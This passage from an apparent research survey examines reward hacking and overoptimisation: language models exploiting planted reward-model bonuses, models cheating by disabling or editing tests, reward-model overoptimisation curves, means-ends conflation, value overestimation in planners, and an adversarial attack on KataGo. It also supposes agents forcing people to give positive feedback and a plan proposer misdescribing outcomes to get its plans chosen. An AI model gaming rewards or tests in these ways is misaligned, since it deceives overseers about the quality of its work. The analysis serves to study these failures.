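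Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws in the reward model instead. They added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and trained a policy with four billion parameters. The bonus was always the same size, but the policy began to exploit it at different times, from step 68 to step 478. In two of the eight runs it never did, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the features were too rare in answers to those tasks. In the other six, exploitation tended to start sooner if the feature had often appeared in good answers early in training. Rewarding good answers may itself have made such features more common.

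Developers can also introduce an exploit by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in one program file and the test for it in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the numbers or the test. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so about 1.2% were cheats.

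After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning led some models to cheat on most problems, and one cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. That model nearly always cheated by disabling the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat without any examples changed the puzzle's target number. But a few examples did not always lead to cheating, and the cheating rate of an eight-billion-parameter model from another family stayed near zero throughout.

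These experiments tested trained policies, not planners that rank outcomes by a value function. They support the part of the cleaning example that applies to both, which is that an exploit has to occur before reward can make it more common. If a reward-model optimiser can simulate the exploit and score it, the exploit does not have to occur first.

### Changing the example

In each of the following variations, the reward model's error about the photo remains uncorrected. Whether the planner recovers from its waxing mistake, and whether it waits a long time before using the photo, depend more on the details.

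Suppose that waxing permanently seals dirt into an antique floor. The planner overestimates the value of waxing, so it waxes in the first episode and receives the low reward only after the floor is ruined. The reward-model optimiser never waxes, because it calculates beforehand that waxing scores only 1. Acting on an overestimate is a good way to correct it only if the action does no lasting damage to the agent or its surroundings.

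Suppose instead that the photo, once up, can never come down. The reward-model optimiser puts it up immediately. The planner does so at its first accident, after about 100 episodes on average instead of 700. Every action then scores 10. If the planner was already cleaning, it keeps cleaning, because cleaning has the highest estimate and now earns even more. If it was still waxing when the accident happened, it waxes forever.

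If the developers switch learning off at the start, the planner keeps waxing and the reward-model optimiser keeps taping up the photo, so neither cleans. If they switch learning off after the planner has waxed six times but before the seventh accident with the photo, the planner will keep cleaning, apart from occasional random movements. This makes the delay permanent, but only because the developers chose the right moment. To do that deliberately, they would need to know which of the robot's estimates were already good enough.

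*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about a possible brain-like form of AI, describes how continued learning can make an agent's motivations fit its reward function too well, so that the agent exploits the function's errors and edge cases. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the agent may force people to give it positive feedback.

An agent could also choose which experiences to learn from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) propose a method in which the agent forecasts its behaviour with and without learning from a new experience. It rates both forecasts with its current estimates and learns from the experience only if the forecast with learning rates at least as high as the one without.

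Suppose the cleaning robot uses such a check, and its forecasts extend far enough to show a change of habit. It would ignore its accidents with the photo, because learning from them would replace cleaning, which it rates at 5, with something it rates at 0.2. But it would also refuse to learn from waxing, because that would replace an action it rates at 8 with one it rates at 5. The actual method partly relies on a learned prediction of reward, which could reveal the waxing mistake if it were accurate for waxing. The check still works best when the agent's estimates are already good.

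Suppose the robot reads in a maintenance note that the photo scores 10, which is true. A reward-model optimiser that can run the reward model learns nothing new. One that has to estimate scores from what it knows about the reward model may start taping up the photo that day. For the planner, as for the warehouse robot, the result depends on whether reading can change its value estimates. If reading moves the photo's estimate just over 49% of the way from 0.2 to 10, the estimate passes 5, and a planner that has stopped waxing switches to the photo in the next episode. Even if the estimates don't change, the note can matter by making accidental taping more likely. If taping becomes ten times as likely, the average wait falls from 700 episodes to 70.

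Finally, a value function can generalise from one exploit to another. Suppose the robot used to work in a house with dust sheets, where it learned that throwing a sheet over the mess scores 10. Its new building has no sheets. But because the value function is a neural network, raising its estimate for the sheet also raised its estimate for the photo, say by half as much. The sheet's estimate rose by 9.8, from 0.2 to 10, so the photo's rose by 4.9, to 5.1. The planner waxes six times, as before, but then goes straight to the photo without cleaning or having an accident.

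The same kind of generalisation can protect the robot. If the developers had trained its estimate for the sheet down to −10, its estimate for the photo would have fallen to −4.9, and the planner would have needed 11 accidental tries instead of seven before it chose the photo over cleaning.

Khalifa and colleagues found that trained policies can carry over exploits in this way. They took models that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle and gave them ordinary programming problems, with a few tests visible and the rest hidden. Some models wrote code that simply returned the answers to the visible tests, although they had received no reinforcement learning on those problems.

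## What happens when a reward model is optimised hard

The photo over the camera was one large error in an otherwise accurate reward model. Real reward models also make small errors on nearly every input, scoring some too high and others too low. These errors roughly cancel over a random sample of plans, but not over the plans an agent picks for their high scores.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose ten plans are equally good, and each plan's score is its true worth plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each score is right on average, but the highest score belongs to the plan with the largest positive error, and on average it is about 1.5σ too high. With 1,000 plans the figure is 3.2σ, and with a million it is 4.9σ. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) warned decision analysts that people who choose the option with the highest estimate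 and take that estimate at face value should expect disappointment.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ widely, because a plan that is much better than the rest is chosen because it is better, not because its value was overestimated. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures, but the pattern remained.

Choosing the plan with the highest score can lead to disappointment without doing harm. If all ten plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing this way and is only wrong about how good its plan is. If the plans differ in quality and the errors are of this simple kind, choosing by score still beats choosing at random, though by less than the scores suggest.

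Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a belief about how good such plans usually are. If true worth varies around an average μ with standard deviation τ, the corrected estimate is

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − μ)

When τ equals σ, the correction moves every score halfway to the average. An agent that chooses by corrected estimates should not expect its choices to turn out worse than estimated, provided the prior and the error sizes are right.

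The correction changes which plan wins only when some scores are noisier than others. If all are equally noisy, it just lowers the winner's estimate. For example, with μ = 0 and τ = 2, a familiar plan that scores 5 with an error of σ = 1 has a corrected estimate of 4.0. A strange plan that scores 8 with σ = 3 has a corrected estimate of 2.5, so the familiar plan wins. If the agent wrongly believes that σ is 1 for both, the strange plan's estimate is 6.4 and it wins instead.

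The remedy therefore depends on knowing where the scores are unreliable, and an agent knows least about this for unfamiliar plans. The lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) raises the same difficulty about where the necessary probability distributions would come from. It suggests looking for a robust, good-enough option instead.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Measuring what hard optimisation does to a real reward model requires knowing how good the selected answers truly are, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they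 optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy, they used the KL divergence. It is zero if two policies give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the change in gold score:

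- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α describes the gain from moving away from the original policy, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Both coefficients differ between the methods and between reward models. The gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt and falls to zero at about 200 billion, long after best-of-n would have become impractical. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

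Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

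Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. The optimiser's curse in its simple form cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues derived the same correction formula as above for a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, and under that formula the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, only more slowly.

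These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model was a reward model. This design cannot detect differences between people's labels and what they want, so the real loss from optimising against human judgements could be larger than the curves show.

### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to data and did not derive them from theory. More recent work explains why the peak exists, when it is absent and how it depends on the amount of human feedback.

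Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better target policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with true rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √(N ε²)

N is the number of sampled answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original policy's answers. C measures coverage, or how readily the original policy gives the target's answers. If the target always gives an answer that the original policy gives once in 100 attempts, C is 100.

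The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because choosing the best of N can make a given answer up to N times as likely as before. A large reward-model error on a rare answer barely affects ε², but selection can make that answer much more common. The average squared error on the selected answers can therefore reach Nε², and the average error can reach √N·ε.

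With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1.03 for 10 answers, 0.20 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. It is lowest at about 160 answers. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the shortfall grows with √N, so a better proof could not remove the second term. Those are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do better.

They also designed an alternative that limits how many times more likely any answer can become, however many answers the program samples. It guarantees a minimum level of performance that extra sampling cannot reduce. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's did not decline in this way. But to set the best limit, a developer would have to know C and ε, a problem much like finding the right prior for Smith and Winkler's correction. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports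 the same rise and fall for best-of-n on GSM8K, and steady improvement with another method that treats uncertain scores pessimistically.

True reward need not fall, however. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call a fall inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods, but their theorem allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, which is too broad. For best-of-n, the result holds if true quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. If quality rises and falls repeatedly, true reward can have several peaks.

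One of their experiments shows that a proxy can mislead even when it disagrees with the true reward on only a small share of answers. They scored 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward everywhere except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. If the disagreement covers the top 5%, a single random answer has a 5% chance of being in that group, the best of 10 has a 40% chance, and the best of 50 has a 92% chance. They also tested a softer rule that picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a smaller λ favours the highest scores less. From about 50 answers on, this rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

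Khalaf and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the best λ or the best number of answers. It requires a sample of true scores, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. Without these, the proxy score can't show when the true score has peaked, because the proxy score keeps rising past that point.

The amount of human feedback matters less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

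√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. This is the arithmetic of the optimiser's curse again. The maximum of n normal draws grows as √(2 ln n), and comparisons help only by identifying good draws. If feedback is the bottleneck, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support would take about a trillion. K should also grow only with the logarithm of M, because a policy that moves further than its feedback supports gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

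Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √(ln M) closely. But for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well (an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), so the data are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root. They have yet to test the law with human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

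### How search and training reach the same errors

Best-of-n can only choose among a fixed policy's answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore easily exploit an error in the reward model that best-of-n cannot, because the fixed policy doesn't produce the answers that trigger it.

Suppose the original policy gives an answer that exploits the reward model once in a million attempts. The reward model scores that answer 10 and every other answer 0. Best-of-16 returns the exploit about 16 times in a million. Best-of-n would have to sample about three million answers per prompt to return it 95% of the time.

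Under training with a KL divergence penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With λ = 2, the exploit's weight rises by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the optimal policy gives the exploit 99.8% of the time while drawing only one sample per prompt.

Real training may never find a reward model's exploits, because a policy has to produce an exploit before reward can reinforce it, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. But a policy that has learned an exploit keeps it after developers disconnect the reward model, whereas exploits from best-of-n sampling stop when they turn off the selection.

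When Gao and colleagues compared the methods directly, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. They don't take this as evidence that reinforcement learning is gentler, because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score but still add to the KL divergence. At equal proxy scores, the methods' gold scores were much more alike, though reinforcement learning's was lower at first and reached a higher peak.

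A KL penalty did not raise that peak. For a given distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated that training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β d ln k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

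Aouad and colleagues found almost identical growth for best-of-n and for the ideal solution, but they approximated the ideal solution by reweighting 8,192 answers sampled from the original policy. An exploit missing from those answers would have been missing from both results. Their comparison shows that two ways of selecting from a sample behave alike, but it is little evidence of what happens when a policy learns to write answers the original would almost never have written.

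A value-guided planner is also subject to the optimiser's curse because it picks the highest of many estimates, but the errors are in its value function rather than in a reward model.

### Reward models that confuse means with ends

The reward model errors described so far are failures to predict what people would say. A reward model can also go wrong when it predicts this accurately. People often praise a step because they expect it to lead to a good result.

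*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. A person compares two short clips, one where the robot moves towards the treasure and one where it moves away, but it doesn't reach the treasure in either. Only the treasure carries a reward, so the standard formula for comparisons implies that the person has no preference. A real person would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. To fit that choice, the reward model has to score squares near the treasure higher, as if being there were good in itself.

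The person judged the clips by value, but the reward model was trained to treat those judgements as reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this conflation in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and prove that it can be total. Suppose people always judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of where it ends, and compare single steps from the same starting point. The starting point contributes equally to both clips, so each choice depends only on the values of the two destinations. With unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

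#### A worked example

It might seem harmless to reward an agent for reaching situations that people value. Marklund and colleagues show otherwise with an environment of three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the means the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
- At the end the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

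Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the means and one at the end. It collects a reward of 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible is −1 per step, which an agent gets by going to the means and staying there.

A state's value here is how much more reward the best policy will collect from that state than from the common state. The last column shows a reward model that is 95% true reward and 5% value.

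| State | True reward | Value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The means has almost the same value as the end because the large reward is only one step away. Mixing in 5% of that value raises the score of the means from −1 to 3.9. The end still scores about 25 times as much, so the reward model looks nearly right.

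Under this score, going round the loop earns 3.9 + 99.95 in 102 steps, or 1.02 per step, while staying at the means earns 3.9 per step. The optimal policy for the reward model is therefore to stay at the means forever, which is the worst policy by the true reward.

With these numbers, about 2% of value in the mixture is enough. In general, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. A larger M makes the means more valuable, so a given share of value adds more to the means' score. A smaller ε makes each trip to the end take longer, so the loop earns less per step. With M at 10,000 and ε at 0.0001, 0.02% of value would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

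The result requires an environment where the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to occupy for a long time. If the agent could always leave the common state at once (ε = 1), the loop would earn about 33 per step even with 5% of value in the mixture, while staying at the means would earn less than 1.

#### Cases outside the example

Some video games have this structure. The longer 2025 version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. To complete the level, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game and any further reward, but the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely. The trained agent climbed the ladder and stayed there.

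The same version gives the example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices could learn to reward the one-minute exercise itself. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the highest-scoring AI therapist would repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A company would presumably notice and correct this, but each correction would remove only one way of earning reward without curing the patient.

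Developers could reward changes in value instead of value itself. In the worked example, the agent would receive an extra 97.1 for reaching the means and 1.9 for going on to the end, and would lose 99.0 on returning to the common state. These amounts cancel out over a full loop, and staying at the means adds nothing, so the best policy is unchanged. But developers would first have to separate value from reward, and a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons has already merged them. Van Roy describes learning the two separately by fitting a reward function and a value function to the same choices. The separation would have to be very good, because 2% of leftover value is enough to cause the problem in the example.

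#### The same numbers used in two ways

The values in the table are all correct. A planner guided by them compares the two outcomes available at the means, 97.1 for staying and 99.0 for moving on. It moves on, and so follows the best policy. An agent that receives the same numbers as reward adds them up at every step. Staying at the means then earns 97.1 per step, compared with only 1.9 for the loop, so the agent stays there, which is the worst policy.

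Using a value estimate to rank outcomes is therefore a different objective from optimising it as a reward, and the two can lead to opposite behaviour even when there are no edge cases and every judgement is correct. A reward-model optimiser runs this risk whenever its reward model has learned from people who were considering later consequences.

A value-guided planner that learns from the same reward model has little protection. The cleaning robot discovered the photo only through a rare accident, but this planner receives the inflated score on its first successful trip, because every route to the end passes through the means. Once its value function has learned how much reward comes from staying at the means, the planner will stay there too.

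## Errors in the planner's own value estimate

The optimiser's curse applies to a value-guided planner's value estimate, V̂, even though the planner does not search for plans that its reward model overrates. Unlike a fixed reward model, V̂ learns partly from its own estimates, so one overestimate can produce others.

### How taking a maximum inflates value estimates

In Q-learning, the target for each update includes the highest estimate among the actions available in the next situation. Suppose a robot never receives any reward, so every true value is 0. It has five actions in each situation, and each estimate has an independent error somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five, which goes into the target, is on average about 0.067 too high.

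Thrun and Schwartz described this bias in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The inflated target then raises the estimates for earlier situations. If new errors of the same size keep appearing, the average estimate settles at γc/(1 − γ). In the robot's world this is 0.6 when γ is 0.9 and 6.6 when γ is 0.99, although no action ever produces a reward. A learner that meets the convergence conditions for Q-learning avoids this overestimation in the long run, but a neural network usually keeps some error however long it trains.

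Overestimation does not always change behaviour. If every estimate were 6.6 too high, the robot would rank its options exactly as before. But the bias is larger where there are more actions to choose from or the estimates are less accurate, and this can change the ranking. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single familiar action worth 1, and another leads to a room with 100 unfamiliar actions, each worth 0.5 but estimated with an error of up to 1 either way. The highest estimate in the second room averages about 1.48, so the robot will usually choose the worse room.

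Robots with many joints have too many possible actions to compare one by one, so their designers often train a policy network to choose actions that the value function rates highly. This network approximates the maximum and introduces the same bias.

### Double estimators and pessimism

The bias arises because the same errors affect both which action is chosen and what value it is given. Double Q-learning separates choosing an action from valuing it by keeping two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and training them on different experiences. To update Q₁, the algorithm finds the action that Q₁ rates highest and then uses Q₂'s estimate for that action in the target. The two sets swap roles at random.

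In the world without rewards, Q₁ might pick an action because its error there is 0.09. Q₂'s error for the same action is just as likely to be negative as positive, so the target is right on average. If the actions differ in true value, Q₁ will sometimes pick an inferior one, and the target will be too low. The method also needs the two networks' errors to be independent, which is hard to achieve when they learn from much the same data.

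A common variant uses the lower of two estimates in the target. For a fixed action in the robot's world, the lower of two independent estimates averages 0.033 below the true value, which offsets part of the upward bias. Underestimates tend to do less damage than overestimates in this kind of learning, because the policy avoids underestimated actions, so those errors seldom spread to other estimates.

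Other methods specifically lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning, designed for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, adds a penalty to the training objective:

α × (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the actions in the data)

One training method reduces the harm from errors in the value estimate by lowering the estimates for actions that the policy favours but the data do not contain. Another trains several value networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the average of their estimates.

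Pessimism makes the planner avoid good options as well as bad ones. Suppose the cleaning robot's networks rate ordinary cleaning at 5 with a spread of 0.2, and steam cleaning, which is really worth 9, at 7 with a spread of 3. If the robot subtracts the spread, ordinary cleaning scores 4.8 and steam cleaning scores 4, so it never tries steam cleaning. Disagreement between the networks also doesn't reveal a mistake that they all make.

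### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, scores short rollouts with both r̂ and V̂. It also trains a policy network, which suggests actions to the planner and supplies the actions assumed in the value function's targets. TD-MPC2 uses the lower of two value estimates in those targets, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that it still overestimates values, sometimes enormously.

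The planner's value estimates exceeded the rewards that the policy network actually collected over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid robot with 61 action dimensions, they were 746% too high in one task and 2,159% too high in another. These tasks differ in more than the number of dimensions, so four results cannot establish that extra dimensions caused the larger errors. The policy network also tends to do worse than the planner, so the estimates would have been closer to what the planner earned. A faulty reward model cannot explain the errors, because the rewards came directly from the simulator.

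Acting on an overestimate usually exposes it, as it did when the cleaning robot waxed the floor. Lin and colleagues explain why this can fail when an agent looks ahead. Their example is a small world with six situations, two of which are endpoints, and a value function that overrates the worse endpoint. When the planner starts on the left, one step of lookahead is enough to find the better endpoint, which has a reward of 10. It always goes there, so it never discovers its mistake about the other endpoint. When it later starts on the right, the same mistake leads it to the worse endpoint. An agent without lookahead would have gone to the overrated endpoint from the left and corrected its estimate straight away.

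In TD-MPC2, value errors can reinforce themselves. The policy network learns to favour actions that the value function overrates, and the value function's training targets assume that the agent will take those actions. The planner looks ahead and chooses different ones, so the training data contain few examples that would show the overrated actions to be poor. As the errors grow, the policy network moves further from the planner's behaviour and gets fewer corrections.

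Looking ahead makes the planner less dependent on V̂. Lin and colleagues prove that, compared with an agent that does not plan, H steps of lookahead multiply the effect of value errors on their performance guarantee by at most γ^(H−1). When γ is 0.99 and H is 3, this factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction in that effect is only 2%.

Their remedy is to keep the policy network close to what the planner has actually done. The network learns to maximise

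Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

The first term favours actions with high estimates, and the second encourages variety. The third term, which is new, penalises the policy network for actions that the planner would rarely have taken, based on μ, the distribution of the planner's past actions. The value function's targets then depend on actions for which there are data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code.

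The method greatly reduced overestimation in all four tasks. Across 14 humanoid tasks, average performance at the end of training was more than double that of TD-MPC2. Across seven other difficult tasks, the average gain was slight and came mainly from the simulated dogs. In two tasks, a policy network that simply imitated the planner's past actions and ignored the value estimates did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from avoiding unfamiliar actions. The planner still picks the highest-scoring plan, but it does better because V̂ is more accurate.

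### Unfamiliar plans in MuZero

A planner with accurate value estimates can still plan badly if its world model or reward predictions are wrong. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied these errors in 80 MuZero agents trained to balance a pole, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout.

Researchers compared the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for sequences of actions with the total that the real environment gave. The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They then tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task). The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the less accurately its model predicted the reward. In two of the three tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate predictions for the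 better policies that the same agents learned later. A search with an early model might therefore miss a better policy because the model's prediction for it is too low.

Next, He and colleagues tested how well the agents could plan with these models. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so the results reflect the quality of the world model and r̂ but not of V̂. MuZero's policy network normally guides the search towards moves to which it assigns high probability. Without this guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model.

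Guided planning did better than the policy network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. In Breakout it did not beat the policy network. The guidance seems to help by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the pole task, plans in a guided search did have smaller prediction errors.

He and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the experiment does not quite show that the unguided search was finding plans whose value the model overestimated. Some of the failure could have come from good plans whose value the model underestimated.

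Ordinary MuZero, with its value network and guidance in place, did much better throughout training than its policy network alone. The results therefore show only that planning with learned estimates works best near familiar behaviour, not that it is useless. A different training objective might help it work further from that behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that also learns to predict its own internal representation of the next situation. He and colleagues suggest that such objectives may generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

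### A blind spot in Go programs

Go is a useful test of value errors because its exact rules give a program a perfect world model and the correct result at the end of every game. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself and chooses moves much as AlphaZero does, with a policy network, a value network and a tree search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search, and about 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. However, the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

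An adversary beat KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones in a ring and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often didn't show that it was losing until one move before the capture.

The rules were correct, but KataGo lost because its value network badly misjudged ring-shaped groups. It also lost when it played without search, choosing moves directly from its policy network, so that network had the same weakness. The researchers compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of one late layer, and later training against the attack changed the same channels.

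More search lowered the adversary's win rate but did not eliminate the weakness. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), the adversary won 97% of games. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Even a search this large relies on the value network to evaluate the positions where it stops, and on the policy network to decide which moves to examine.

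The adversary had learned to create these positions, so KataGo did not find them by itself. However, KataGo chose each of its moves in building the ring while rating its position as nearly won. Ordinary self-play had never corrected this mistake, presumably because neither side had learned to exploit it.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. A pessimistic planner that relied on disagreement between such networks could miss the danger, because the networks might all rate the ring as safe.

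### The planner as an adversary to its own values

In Go a separate program searched for errors in KataGo's estimates. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a planner does the same thing to itself. He starts from the claim that nobody can write down a function that correctly scores every possible future for a complicated goal. A function of the agent's camera images would ignore anything out of view, and a function of its internal model of the world would require the designers to understand that model in advance. The agent must therefore learn a function for scoring imagined futures. (Millidge calls this a utility or reward model, but his argument applies equally to V̂.)

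A learned value estimate will be wrong about some inputs. The planner searches for high scores, and an input that the estimate scores too highly may be easier to find than a plan that solves the problem. When it is, a strong search will choose strange futures with mistakenly high scores over ordinary good ones.

Millidge is fairly hopeful. If search becomes too strong for the learned value function, he expects it to pick plans that fit random noise in that function, which would produce incoherent behaviour rather than steady pursuit of an alien goal. The quality of the agent's values would then limit how effectively it can act. He also expects values to generalise about as well as other abilities if the same kind of network learns both.

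Critics reply that an agent can be perfectly coherent while pursuing a mistaken goal. An agent that always maximises the same function makes consistent choices, whether or not anyone intended that function. For example, V̂ might come to depend on what the agent's sensors register instead of what happens in the world. The agent could then consistently work to control its sensors.

Whether a planner is more likely to keep changing course or to pursue overrated outcomes steadily depends on the errors in its value estimate. Suppose a warehouse robot's value function has thousands of small, unrelated errors, and its search samples different plans at every step. The robot may set off towards one overrated outcome, then find another a moment later and turn round. If instead the value function overrates anything shiny, every search will lead to much the same place, and the robot will steadily collect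 shiny objects. Even scattered errors can produce steady behaviour if the search keeps finding the same overrated outcome.

The experiments give mixed evidence. Lin and colleagues report that TD-MPC2's humanoids made exaggerated movements, consistent with their inflated value estimates, and often failed at their tasks, which looks more like what Millidge predicted. KataGo's error was stable enough for a person to learn and exploit repeatedly, while the rest of its play remained excellent. This counts against the idea that strong search would mostly find random noise, although the error made KataGo lose games rather than giving it a new goal.

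Millidge also suggests that an agent could learn how uncertain its values are. In very unfamiliar situations, it would then have almost no preference between actions, which he considers almost certainly safe. This would require the agent to recognise when its estimates are unreliable, but KataGo was more than 99% confident in positions it had completely misjudged. Having no preference can also be dangerous, for example if a car on a mountain road is indifferent between steering left and right.

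### When the plan proposer has aims of its own

So far, the planner has searched only for plans with a high value estimate. In a more capable agent, the component that proposes plans might be a large network that contains far more information about the world than the value function does. If training gave this component its own aims, it could use the value function's errors to get its preferred plans chosen.

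Suppose V̂ correctly rates an honest plan at 5. The proposer prefers another plan, which is really worth 1 but which V̂ rates at 9 because it resembles plans that earned high rewards in training. If the proposer suggests this plan, the planner will choose it. If the proposer also predicts each plan's outcome, it could instead get its preferred plan chosen by describing a bad outcome as good. Neither method requires a flaw in the reward model, and V̂ may have been accurate about every plan the agent carried out in training.

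One reason to doubt this scenario is that engineers would train the proposer's world model to make accurate predictions. Training would search among possible models of the world rather than all possible computer programs, and it would be unlikely to produce a second planning agent inside a system that already has a planner. Continued learning is another safeguard. If the proposer's top-ranked plans bring less reward than V̂ predicted, further learning will lower V̂ for similar plans.

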